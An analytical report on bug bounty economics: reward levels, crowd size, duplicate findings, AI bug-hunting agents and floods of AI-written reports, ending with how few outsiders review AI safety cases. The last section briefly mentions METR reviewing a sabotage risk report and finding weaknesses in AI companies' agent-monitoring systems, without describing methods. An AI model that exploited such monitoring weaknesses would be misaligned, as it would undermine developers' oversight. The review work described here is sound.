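In the same survey, 68% said they had moved towards more complex flaws with higher bounties because of AI, and 72% named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. Business logic flaws are weaknesses in how a company's processes work, such as a refund procedure that customers can abuse. They can occur in programs of any age, so researchers may find new opportunities by looking for a different kind of flaw instead of moving to a new program.

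## Whether to court top researchers or widen the crowd

A company that wants to hear about more serious flaws can try to get more work from the researchers who already find the most, or to attract more people. Higher rewards could do either. The best evidence on their effect comes from Google, which in July 2024 raised the top reward in its main bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards there had barely changed since 2013. The address leak on google.com, worth $13,337 in early 2025, would have earned at most $5,000 before the increase.

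### Google's 2024 reward increase

Wang and colleagues, a team mostly from Google, analysed 957 flaws that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. The data cover Google's main program and the Cloud program that Google split off from it in October 2024. Two other Google programs, one for abuse of its services and one for open-source software, kept their old rewards and serve as a comparison. In those programs, 199 researchers reported 367 flaws. The study excludes later reports because AI tools for finding flaws spread in 2025 and other companies raised their own rewards. It also excludes flaws from research grants and live events.

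After the increase, the main program received an average of 48.3 flaws a month, up from 35.4, a rise of 37%. The comparison programs went from 14.9 to 16.5, a rise of 11%. (The main program's averages add up to 927 flaws over the two years, so 957 may be a misprint.)

The response differed greatly by type of flaw. In the table below, elasticity is the percentage change in flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment per flaw. "Top tier" means flaws in the systems where an attack would do the most damage, and "high merit" means reports that reviewers marked as exceptional. The categories overlap.

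| Type of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Average reward before | Average reward after | Elasticity (95% interval) | Cost per extra flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) | $11,500 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) | $17,100 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) | $16,800 |
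| Top tier | ~0.3 | ~3.3 | — | — | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) | — |

The last column is a calculation from the others:

cost per extra flaw = new average reward + old average reward / elasticity

The first term is the reward for the extra flaw itself. The second is the raise Google gave on flaws researchers would have reported anyway, which is why extra flaws are expensive when elasticity is low. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase, as the calculation assumes, an extra high-merit flaw cost about 1.3 times the new average reward for such flaws, while an extra flaw of any kind cost 2.7 times the new overall average.

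The top-tier elasticity of 7.24 is based on very few flaws. The published shares imply that researchers reported about six in the 18 months before Google raised rewards and 20 in the six months after. With ten earlier flaws instead of six, the elasticity would have been about 4. Google also redrew the product categories in its reward table at the same time, so reviewers may have placed some flaws in a higher tier than before. The high-merit figure doesn't depend on tiers, but it is also based on few reports, 27 before the increase and 28 after.

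The overall figure of 0.21 is close to the 0.1 to 0.2 that HackerOne's internal records imply. It may be too low, because the average payment depends on which flaws are reported as well as on the reward table. In the comparison programs, the average payment rose 76% although their reward tables didn't change. If a shift towards serious flaws also raised the average in the main program, the true increase in rewards was smaller than 177%, and the response was stronger than 0.21.

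### Whether the higher rewards caused the increase

A higher monthly average could also come from a trend that began before July 2024. To check for this, Wang and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one straight line to the months before the change and another to the months after it:

Y = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂DT + ε

Here Y is the number of flaws in a month, T is the number of months since July 2024, and D is 1 from July 2024 onwards and 0 before. The coefficient β₁ is the gap between the two lines in July 2024, β₂ is the change in slope, and ε is random variation.

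For all flaws, the gap was about ten a month, but the interval runs from a fall of eight to a rise of 28, so the test can't show that the rewards changed the total. For top-tier flaws, the gap was 2.3 a month, and if the rewards had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. For high-merit flaws, the gap was 4.0 a month, and that probability was 7%.

This test looks for a sudden jump, but serious flaws can take months to find, and word of the new rewards may have spread slowly. The test could easily miss a gradual effect with only six months of data after the change.

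When Cloud products, which supplied about 40% of the main program's flaws before the split, are excluded, the total no longer increases, but top-tier and high-merit flaws still do. Publicity around the new Cloud program may therefore explain some of the overall rise. A large grant that Google offered in December 2024 to a small group of top researchers in the main program may also have held down the total outside Cloud, because it drew them away from their usual work there. The evidence that higher rewards brought in more high-value flaws is thus much better than the evidence that they brought in more flaws overall.

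### Who found the extra flaws

Wang and colleagues define a veteran as anyone who had reported to the program before the increase. Veterans found more of the top-tier and high-merit flaws than before, but their share of all flaws stayed about the same as in earlier six-month periods. Some veterans seem to have shifted their effort from middling flaws to valuable ones.

The number of newcomers each month didn't rise. Most newcomers still never found a flaw that Google passed on to a product team after the increase, but several of the new arrivals were unusually productive in their first six months. The gain did not depend on a single outlier, and none of these people had moved from another Google program. Researchers rarely moved between Google's programs, probably because each covers different software.

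To explain this pattern, Wang and colleagues divide researchers into two types. Professionals treat finding flaws as a major source of income, so they respond to pay. Incidental researchers come across flaws while using a product or look for them as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying them more than that has little effect. Since most participants are incidental, a large raise can change what the program receives without changing the number of participants.

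The split fits the results, but the data don't show which researchers belong to which type. The productive newcomers may have been more experienced than earlier newcomers, or they may have been similar people who worked harder because the pay was better. They may also have come from other companies' programs. If so, Google's gain was partly a loss for those companies, and if they all raised pay at once, the increase would achieve less than Google's did alone.

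Wang and colleagues also caution that the number of undiscovered flaws changes as Google updates its software. Top-tier and high-merit reports tapered off in late 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the more accessible flaws, while the number of newcomers grew. New AI tools and new programs for AI products had appeared by then, so it is hard to attribute either change to the 2024 rewards.

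### The case for courting top researchers

*Fixing a Hole*, the study of HackerOne and Facebook by Ellis and colleagues, recommends designing bounty programs around the most productive researchers. Trail of Bits lists its three proposals:

- Make programs invitation-only, so that top researchers don't lose bounties, even for easy flaws, to less skilled people.
- Pay more for each further valid report from the same person, to discourage people from leaving for other programs.
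- Give talented researchers grants that pay even if they find nothing.

The first proposal would also reduce the work of sorting through reports. Only 4% to 5% of the reports sent to the public programs of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment.

Trail of Bits replies that a company following this advice might as well hire the top researchers as consultants, on terms it can control. Invitation-only programs are also hard for newcomers to enter, because they need access to build the reputation that would get them invited. Trail of Bits sells such consulting, but Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the chapter, took a similar view of where skilled people should work. According to Infosecurity Magazine, she wrote on Twitter that independent researchers would be better off doing commissioned security tests or joining a company's staff, and called the power of "many eyes" a myth.

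Marten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, objected that the study had used only a fragment of the company's data. He agreed that top performers were orders of magnitude more productive than newcomers, but said that many newcomers rose quickly.

The low earnings that Trail of Bits cites weaken its case for consultants. If Facebook's top seven researchers earned so little, Facebook paid much less for their findings than a security engineer's salary, which is a good deal for the company, though perhaps a bad one for the researchers. Consultants would probably find more, since they work set hours and may have access to source code, but nobody has compared what the two approaches cost per flaw.

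Google's experience is a reason to be cautious about making a program invitation-only. The productive newcomers of 2024 had no record in Google's other programs, so invitations based on Google's own records would have missed them. Invitations based on a bug bounty platform's records might have reached some of them, but only those who had worked on that platform.

A company that raises payments for repeat finders pays more for the same flaw when a prolific researcher reports it, so it overpays for simple flaws from people who would have stayed anyway. Raising rewards for serious flaws attracts many of the same researchers, and the company doesn't have to decide in advance who they are.

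Grants are harder to judge. The December 2024 grant shows that they can redirect top researchers, but it also took them away from other work. Because Wang and colleagues removed grant-funded flaws from their data, the study doesn't show whether Google gained more from the grant than it lost. Grants make the most sense for systems where the chance of finding a flaw is so low that few researchers would look without guaranteed pay.

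Organisations have some reason to try to keep the researchers they already have. In *Making Markets for Information Security*, Wachs (2022) studied more than 14,000 researchers who reported about 125,000 flaws to over 500 organisations on HackerOne from 2014 to 2021, and found that they increasingly specialised in particular organisations. Wachs suggests that the platform's public information helped researchers and organisations find good matches. If so, an organisation that loses a specialist also loses knowledge that a replacement would need time to learn. The data cover only publicly listed reports, about a fifth of HackerOne's total.

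### The case for a larger crowd

Maillart and colleagues, by contrast, recommend spending resources on recruiting people new to a program rather than on keeping those who have done well. They argue that each person can find only a limited number of flaws in any one product. If so, a newcomer with a different background can find flaws that existing participants would miss.

Maillart and colleagues see researchers as economic complements rather than substitutes. Their example is Uber, which launched a program in 2016 partly to identify and hire the best participants. Hiring them would make sense if they could do the work of everyone else. Maillart and colleagues think it may backfire, because people who don't expect a job offer could lose interest and the crowd would stop renewing itself.

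An invented example shows how complements work. Suppose a product has 80 flaws of familiar kinds and 20 unusual ones. A top researcher has a 50% chance of finding each familiar flaw but only a 2% chance of finding each unusual one. An occasional researcher has a 5% chance with either kind. If everyone searches independently, the expected number of additional flaws is:

| Already searching | Flaws added by one more top researcher | Flaws added by ten occasional researchers |
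|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 40 |
| One top researcher | 20 | 24 |
| Two top researchers | 10 | 16 |

At first, one top researcher is as useful as a group of ten occasional researchers. Once two top researchers are at work, adding the group helps about 50% more than adding a third top researcher, because the group finds more of the unusual flaws. If occasional researchers were as poor as top researchers at finding unusual flaws, this advantage would shrink to about 11%.

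Evidence from Wooyun, the Chinese platform where people reported flaws mainly for prestige, fits the example. In *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors*, Zhao, Grossklags and Chen (2014) concluded that more participation brings more diversity, which makes the search more productive. According to Peters, most of the 191 productive researchers specialised in two common flaws, cross-site scripting and SQL injection (tricking a website into running an attacker's database commands). The other 3,063 accounted for more of the less common flaws, such as those in access controls and a site's business logic.

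As Wooyun grew, its members reported more high-severity flaws and turned to less popular websites. Zhao and colleagues advised that companies "should not only focus on the top contributors" but also attract as many others as possible (quoted in Campus Technology, *Research Examines Role of White Hat Hacker Community*, 2015).

This advice may not apply to a single company. Wooyun covered almost any website, so a growing crowd could spread out to new targets, but a company with one app has no other targets to offer. The trend over time is also weak evidence that the larger crowd caused the greater variety, since websites and attack methods changed during the same three and a half years.

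### Whether more researchers bring more flaws

Maillart and colleagues also compared the number of researchers with the number of rewarded flaws in 35 public HackerOne programs. Rewarded flaws rose as h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers, so a program with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many rewarded flaws.

This doesn't show that doubling a program's crowd would more than double its finds. A large, popular product has more flaws and also attracts more people, so finds and crowd size would rise together even if extra people contributed little. The data consist of rewards, so h apparently counts only people who earned at least one, and leaves out those who submitted only duplicate or invalid reports.

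The rush of newcomers to Bugcrowd at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic is a better test because it allows a comparison of the same platform before and after its crowd grew. Under the h^1.10 rule, the 72% rise in active researchers should have raised paid reports by about 82%, but they rose by only about 21%. Total submissions rose from 21,157 in spring 2019 to 53,098 a year later, so there were about 45 extra submissions for each extra paid report.

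Most of the waste came from duplicate reports rather than incompetence. People who joined Bugcrowd in spring 2020 made 20,118 submissions, of which 53% were valid, compared with 45% for the whole platform a year earlier. Zrahia and colleagues estimate that if demand from companies had kept pace with the influx, programs would have paid for more than twice as many reports. That estimate assumes the newcomers would have been as successful on the additional programs as researchers were in an ordinary year. The count of paid reports also omits new flaws found in programs that offer no money.

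### How often people find the same flaw

Researchers seldom found the same security flaws in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, which suggests that they are not interchangeable. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021) examined Chromium's public records of 17,826 flaws and 3,343 duplicate reports from 2008 to early 2021. Only about 10% of the flaws had more than one finder. Those flaws averaged nearly two duplicates each, so much of the repeated effort went to a small set of flaws.

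The 10% figure partly reflects how quickly Google fixes problems. Developers fixed half of the flaws within eight days of the first report, which left little time for anyone else to find them. Sivagnanam and colleagues therefore also estimated the daily chance of rediscovery before users receive a fix, which is about 2% on the first day and 0.2% on the tenth. The daily chances add up to only about 9% over 100 days without a fix, so most Chromium flaws would have stayed unreported for months if their first finder had not looked.

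Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, extended the data to September 2022 and added Firefox. They separated flaws in stable releases, which ordinary users run, from those that appear only in development versions:

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found more than once | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
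| Outside researchers with a report | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days to fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

Chromium's stable releases had more than six times as many outside researchers as its development versions, and flaws there stayed open nearly seven times as long. Yet flaws in stable releases were rediscovered at only twice the rate. Atefi and colleagues conclude that these flaws are harder to find, because people catch the easy ones during development. They recommend encouraging researchers to spend more time on development versions.

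Rediscovery was most common soon after the first report, and some flaws stayed hidden for a long time. This suggests that there is a limited pool of easy flaws that several people find around the same time, and many others that few people would ever find. Critical flaws were more likely than average to have several finders, perhaps because their high rewards attract more people. Raising those rewards further may therefore bring more duplicates as well as more new flaws.

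Duplicates made up about 16% of Chromium's valid reports. On Bugcrowd, 64% of valid reports in spring 2019 earned nothing, largely because they were duplicates. The comparison is rough, since Chromium's total includes flaws found by Google's own staff and tools, and some Bugcrowd programs never pay. But it suggests that extra researchers duplicate others' findings much less often on a complex browser than on the typical Bugcrowd target.

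### Whether outsiders find different flaws from staff

Bounty programs are useful mainly when outsiders find flaws that a company's staff would miss. In Chromium's stable releases, memory errors (where a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it) made up 43% of the flaws that Google's staff found by hand, 30% of those found by its automated tools, and 22% of those found by outside researchers. Outsiders found relatively more flaws in the user interface.

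Sivagnanam and colleagues tested whether reports from outsiders and staff differed in severity, type, affected component and programming language. All the differences were statistically significant, but with thousands of reports even a small difference would be. Their test results can be converted to a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap), which gives about 0.15 for severity, a small difference, and roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for affected component. Outsiders and staff therefore differ more in which components they report bugs in than in how severe those bugs are.

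The two studies differ on severity. Sivagnanam and colleagues found that staff reports were more likely than outside reports to concern high or critical flaws, while Atefi and colleagues found that outsiders reported more of the critical flaws than insiders. This may be because the later study combined staff with automated tools, and because about half of the outside reports in the earlier study had no severity label.

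Finding the flaws that attackers would use matters most. In the earlier study, outside researchers had reported 92 of the 170 Chromium flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. The later study used a different method and identified only 37 such flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, so any comparison is tentative. All the exploited Chromium flaws in that study affected stable releases, compared with 79% of outside reports. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component that outsiders rarely reported on. Companies could offer more for flaws in such components, whichever researchers they hope to attract.

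These results support inviting outsiders, but they don't show whether a company needs many of them. Neither study separates Chromium's most productive outside researchers from people who reported a single flaw. If the top 50 reported most of the user-interface flaws, a small private program could provide the same benefit. Chromium's records include reporters' email addresses, so someone could check how many serious flaws came only from occasional researchers, and how often a top researcher later found the same flaws.

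### When each policy makes sense

Opening a program to more people is worthwhile if

v > b + c/q

where v is the value to the company of learning about one more flaw, b is the bounty, c is the cost of checking a report, and q is the share of the extra reports that describe a new flaw. If checking a report costs $50, the cost of checking per new flaw is:

| Share of extra reports that are new flaws | Example | Checking cost per new flaw |
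|---|---|---|
| 50% | hypothetical, accurate crowd with little overlap | $100 |
| 5% | large public programs in *Fixing a Hole* | $1,000 |
| 2.2% | Bugcrowd, spring 2020 | $2,250 |

A large company with many products can easily justify spending $1,000 to learn about a serious flaw, but a small one that receives mostly minor reports may not be able to, especially if the extra work delays its response to the serious ones. A wide crowd also makes sense when a program is new, because many flaws remain and the company doesn't yet know who is good at finding them. Later, a crowd is most useful for products that change often or cover many different technologies.

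Inviting a small group is better when a system is confidential, when reviewers can't keep up with reports, or when finding anything takes weeks of study. In those cases, a large crowd mostly adds reports of shallow bugs. The company should still give unknown researchers a way to join, such as a public program for its less sensitive systems, because researchers often drop out and a fixed group will shrink.

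Higher rewards for serious flaws make sense for a company whose existing researchers could find such flaws but don't think it's worth the effort. Google seems to have been in that position after more than a decade of nearly unchanged rewards. Raising all rewards equally is much less efficient, because most of the extra money goes to flaws the company would have heard about anyway. A company that already pays more than its competitors may get a weaker response than Google did.

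Unlike a single program, a platform gains nothing overall when a researcher leaves one of its programs for another. Recruiting new people increases the total amount of searching if the platform can spread them out better than Bugcrowd did in 2020. Maillart and colleagues suggest pointing new members towards older programs, where fewer people are looking.

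## How automated bug-finding changes who finds the bugs

AI tools can spread findings across more people or concentrate them among fewer. They help newcomers find and write up flaws that used to require an expert. But people with good agents, money for computing and the judgement to recognise a real flaw can now search hundreds of programs at once.

### Agents on HackerOne in 2025

HackerOne began admitting bug-finding agents, which it calls hackbots, in February 2025. Over five months, 49% of their reports were valid, according to HackerOne, and they did best on surface-level flaws such as simple cross-site scripting.

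The most successful agent, from the security startup XBOW, reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. Prins writes in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that this ranking is based on reputation. The agent's score was nearly 25% above the closest human's, according to TechSpot. It then ranked first worldwide for the second quarter of 2025.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of its reports, which the table sets beside those of a two-person project from 2026:

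| Outcome | XBOW, 2025 | Thacker and JD, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved or triaged | 433 | 77, including some in review |
| Awaiting a verdict | 158 | included above |
| Duplicate | 208 | 35 |
| Informative or not applicable | 245 | 14 |
| Total | 1,044 | 126 |

Programs had reached a verdict on 886 of XBOW's reports and accepted 433 of them, or 49%. Counting duplicates as valid raises the figure to 72%. HackerOne's 49% may also exclude duplicates, and if XBOW filed most of the agents' reports, the two 49% figures largely describe the same data. XBOW also states that program owners confirmed every submission as a real problem, but this conflicts with the 245 reports that were closed as informative or not applicable.

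The 49% accuracy includes the effect of automatic checks and human review. XBOW's checks included opening the target site in a browser to see whether the attack code ran, and its security staff reviewed each report before submitting it.

The ranking is also a weak measure of earnings. Of the 433 accepted reports, 303 were marked as triaged but not resolved, mostly in programs that take reports without offering a bounty.

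XBOW stopped trying to climb the rankings soon afterwards. Waisman wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* (August 2025) that the company would focus on customers who want to test software before release, and would keep using HackerOne for experiments.

### One account, many people

HackerOne now has a separate leaderboard for collectives, because an account like XBOW's represents a whole company. Suppose 100 researchers find five flaws each and one company account finds 500. The company's account, about 1% of all accounts, has half of the findings. If 25 employees split the company's work equally and were counted separately, each would have only 2% of the findings. Concentration measured by account therefore reflects who controls the findings rather than how many people produced them.

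Separate leaderboards don't show how people compare with agents, because a researcher who runs ten agents from a personal account still ranks as an individual. Rankings also leave out how much each search cost and how many targets it covered. XBOW built a scoring system to choose promising targets from hundreds of thousands, so its rank partly reflects the scale of its search.

### Small teams and newcomers

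In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker (2026) describes an agent built with JD, a friend who works full-time as a cardiologist. The agent found 126 flaws in about five months, 70% of them high-severity or critical. Agents had therefore progressed well beyond the surface-level flaws of 2025.

At first, about 80% of the agent's findings were false. A second agent, whose only job was to disprove them, cut that to about 60%. Yet programs dismissed only 11% of the reports in the table, so many false findings must have been filtered out before they became reports. Thacker puts the share of real flaws at 89%, but this counts reports still in review as real. Someone else had already reported at least 28% of the flaws.

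A newcomer who adopts AI tools doesn't automatically catch up with leading researchers. Thacker and JD had each already spent about a year building tools for AI-assisted searching, and they knew which kinds of flaw to look for. Other leading researchers use AI too. HackerOne has profiled one with more than $1 million in earnings who uses agents to increase output. Every team at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin used language models, according to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026).

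Some people with no background in security now find real flaws. In *7 CVEs, $96, and the Market That Stopped Paying* (2026), a land surveyor named Alex, who writes no code, describes finding, for $96, seven flaws that received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. We can't tell from one success how many others tried and found nothing.

AI tools can sometimes find bugs without much computing power. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes Eddie Zhang's test of several AI tools on an unpublished flaw in a web application. One autonomous agent missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Leading models found it only some of the time. A model running on local hardware found it every time, because a simple program made it go through the code file by file.

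That search took 120 million tokens, which would be expensive to buy from a cloud provider but cost little more than electricity on a machine the researcher already owns. The same setup later found a previously unknown flaw in another product within eight hours, though someone still had to build the setup and check its findings.

### When running more agents pays

In a newsletter, Thacker argues that once an agent earns more in bounties than it costs to run, its owner will run as many copies as possible across every program. If searching one program cost $100, searching each of HackerOne's roughly 1,950 programs once would cost about $195,000, which a well-funded company could afford but most newcomers could not.

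Competition limits the profit. Suppose n owners run equally good agents on the same target, each at a cost of c, and all find the same flaw, which carries a bounty of b. Only the first report earns money, so each owner can expect b/n. More owners will join until

b/n = c, or n = b/c

If ten owners each spent $100 on a search and reported the same flaw for a single $1,000 bounty, they would break even on average, and nine of the ten reports would be duplicates. An owner who could search for $50, or whose agent found flaws that the others missed, would still make a profit. Cheap computing and unusual methods therefore become more valuable as more people use ordinary agents.

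HackerOne is already seeing this kind of duplication. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports more duplicates in programs with open-source code, because several researchers run AI scanners on the same files. *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026) warns that people who use the same models share the same blind spots. Sprague's company sells access to human researchers, but the point weakens the case for a larger crowd, because that case depends on newcomers searching differently.

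### AI companies that scan in bulk

AI companies also search for flaws themselves. The best-documented case is curl, an open-source tool for transferring data that is built into many phones and computers. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg describes a November 2026 email from Anthropic's scanning service that listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The curl team, which had asked to join the service, confirmed five of them, or 11%. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no security impact, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong.

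In September, Luna Tong at Anthropic had used the same service to find one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, according to Stenberg. The vulnerability could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine in rare conditions.

Other companies have scanned curl too. A Trail of Bits engineer, in some form of cooperation with OpenAI, spent a week on the code and listed 22 issues. When Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* described the work, the curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. According to *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months up to May, and probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities.

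By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Six of them, about 7%, are known to have come from Anthropic's scanner, so a single company's scans have not replaced outside reporters. But many of those reporters may be using models from the same few companies. The list of reporters could therefore look diverse even if much of the searching depended on two or three models, which is the reverse of the problem with XBOW's account.

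### From weak reports to too many reports

The curl project paid bounties from April 2019 to January 2026. It confirmed about 87 vulnerabilities in that time and paid over $100,000, according to The Stack. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the rewards because worthless AI-written reports took a long time to disprove and were wearing down the team. He said some reporters also tried to twist minor findings into critical vulnerabilities.

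Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl security moves again* that the project moved its reporting to GitHub, found that this worked badly, and returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. By April the weak reports had largely stopped. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that nearly every report now involved AI, but that most were of very high quality and 15% to 16% described a confirmed vulnerability. That share was at least as high as in 2024.

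Removing the money may have driven away people who were submitting guesses, but better models also arrived in February and could have improved the reports anyway. At Elastic, a software company that still runs a bounty program, the proportion of useful reports fell in the first half of 2026, and analysts spend most of their time on reports they eventually reject. This fits the idea that money attracts weak reports, though the two programs cover very different products.

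Better reports did not reduce the curl team's workload. At a confirmation rate of 15% to 16%, the team must check six or seven reports for each vulnerability it confirms. In May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day (Stenberg's post, quoted in Willison, 2026, *The pressure*). The team confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the bounty produced in nearly seven years.

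HackerOne (2026) announced in April that its submissions had also surged, growing 76% in a year and reaching a record in March. It confirmed about 25% as exploitable, a rate it described as steady. Lee reports that submissions in the third quarter were 130% higher than a year earlier.

The steady rate is hard to reconcile with HackerOne's annual totals, in which valid reports rose only about 9% in the year to June 2026. If submissions had been 76% higher from February to June and unchanged before that, the year's total would have risen by about 32%, and so would valid reports if their share had stayed constant. Many of the spring reports may still have been under review in June, "exploitable" and "valid" may mean different things, or the share of valid reports may have fallen. HackerOne published the 25% figure while launching a product that checks reports for customers.

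### How programs have responded

Open-source projects have taken some of the strongest measures, because small teams often have to check every report and fix the flaws. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in widely used open-source software, paused its payouts. HackerOne said people were finding flaws faster than projects could fix them. Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript on servers, depended on that money and now accepts reports without paying for them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

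In March 2026, Google's open-source bug bounty program began requiring stronger proof and stopped accepting AI-generated submissions, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Garland's *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (2026) reports that Google had suspended the paid program by October and promised an update in early 2027. Splunk reports that two smaller companies, Superthread and Winston AI, also closed their programs, though Winston AI's closure was temporary.

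Google has also changed its bug bounties. It raised Android rewards, prioritizing high-impact flaws that AI tools struggle to detect, and reduced Chrome payouts, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

The curl team refused all vulnerability reports during July 2026, and Stenberg (2026) said the break was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since October 26, the team has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub so that others can help assess them. Only more serious flaws go privately through HackerOne, and neither change brought back the rewards.

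HackerOne now requires researchers to verify their identity before reporting to a bounty program. It also gives companies more control over who can submit to public programs and how much they can submit. AI agents process close to half of all reports, mainly by closing obvious spam, duplicates and invalid claims. If the researcher comments on a closed report, a person reviews it.

### Why restrictions favour established researchers

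A reviewer who can't check everything has good reason to start with reports from people who have been right before. In a hypothetical example, a program can check only 250 reports. Established researchers send 150, half of them valid, and newcomers send 500, 10% of them valid.

| Order of checking | Valid reports from established researchers | Valid reports from newcomers | Total | Newcomers' share |
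|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29 | 19 | 48 | 40% |
| Established researchers first | 75 | 10 | 85 | 12% |

The company finds 77% more valid reports if it reads established researchers' reports first. But this leaves 40 of the newcomers' 50 valid reports unread, so the newcomers who wrote them gain no reputation from them.

HackerOne's system routes reports by severity and the researcher's record, among other factors. Lee says past data help it prioritise a trusted researcher over a new account that relies entirely on automated tools. It also uses the data to identify promising newcomers.

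If the program eventually checks every report, a later place in the queue delays payment but doesn't change who reported first. Limits on who may submit hurt newcomers more, because someone else can report a flaw while they are shut out. If reviewers are also more lenient towards high-reputation researchers, that would add to newcomers' disadvantage.

The surge has affected public programs more than private ones, which gives companies a reason to switch to invitation-only access. Lee doesn't say how many have done so. When a public program closes or stops paying, unknown researchers also lose a place to build a record.

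Automated checking could reduce this dependence on reputation. If software can easily reproduce a flaw, who reported it matters much less. Reading the report's text alone is not enough. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5, a 2025 model, to judge HackerOne reports, it identified only 28% of the invalid ones in their test set. HackerOne says its current agents match or beat human analysts on clear-cut cases, and it is improving agents that reproduce flaws.

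### Which effect is stronger so far

AI tools have probably spread flaw reporting across more people, at least in open-source software. Stenberg says most reports to a project like curl come from first-time reporters. But one-time reporters were common before AI, and he gives no earlier figure for comparison. Pseudonyms also make it hard to tell how many different people are sending reports.

Pay seems more likely to become concentrated among a few researchers. Several of the programs that stopped paying were open to anyone, and some of the remaining money is moving towards flaws that are hard for AI tools to find. Experienced researchers have better access to private programs and can judge which of an AI agent's findings are real.

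Payouts have not kept up with the number of reports. HackerOne's payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026. If submissions rose 76% over the same period, the average payout per submission fell by about 28%. Newcomers with duplicate or invalid reports may account for most of that fall, but the totals don't show how the losses were divided among researchers.

HackerOne's figure of 39% for its top 100 researchers' share of bounty pay covers the year to June 2025, before the surge, so it can't show whether pay has since become more concentrated. That would take the same figure for the following year and the number of people who earned a bounty. For findings, curl's public advisories link to the original reports, so anyone could count how many people reported the 81 vulnerabilities and compare the top reporters' share with earlier years.

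## What this implies when few people can check AI safety claims

AI companies that say a model is safe also depend on a small number of skilled outsiders to find mistakes in that claim. They increasingly present their reasoning in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, a company might argue that a model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, and support this with test results and reasons to think the tests would have revealed the ability.

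Critics of a safety case look for defeaters, the field's term for objections that undermine a claim. Developers can also look for them, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers a checklist that includes whether they have sought evidence against their own claim. But a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to stop looking too soon. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, recommended outside review and more people with the expertise to do it.

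### Who checks safety claims

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) identifies only a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government bodies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Developers also invite red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, and some run bounties and contests open to a wider group.

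METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments. One concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, meaning that it would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic calls that argument a risk report, but it is in effect a safety case.

A small METR team received Anthropic's unredacted sabotage risk report on February 11, 2026, asked for more information on over two dozen points and finished an updated review three weeks later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates 15 claims. The team agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one, but found significant problems with the reasoning behind seven of the 15. Anthropic had already revised the report after seeing a first version of the review, so METR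 dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them. It also tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems, and a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's. They found new weaknesses at both companies, so one or two people can do productive work if they have access.

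Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes METR's Beth Barnes as saying that independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" and struggle to read and respond to every safety claim developers make. Money is only part of the problem, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026, nearly as much as HackerOne's programs paid in the year to June 2025.

In *METR DFIR Role*, a hostile account of METR's work, Ottenheimer (2026) reports that METR advertised a computer forensics job at $402,048 to $578,583 a year. Even the lower figure is well above the average of $269,000 earned by researchers ranked 11th to 100th on HackerOne. Such salaries suggest that qualified people are scarce, though they may also reflect what AI companies pay.

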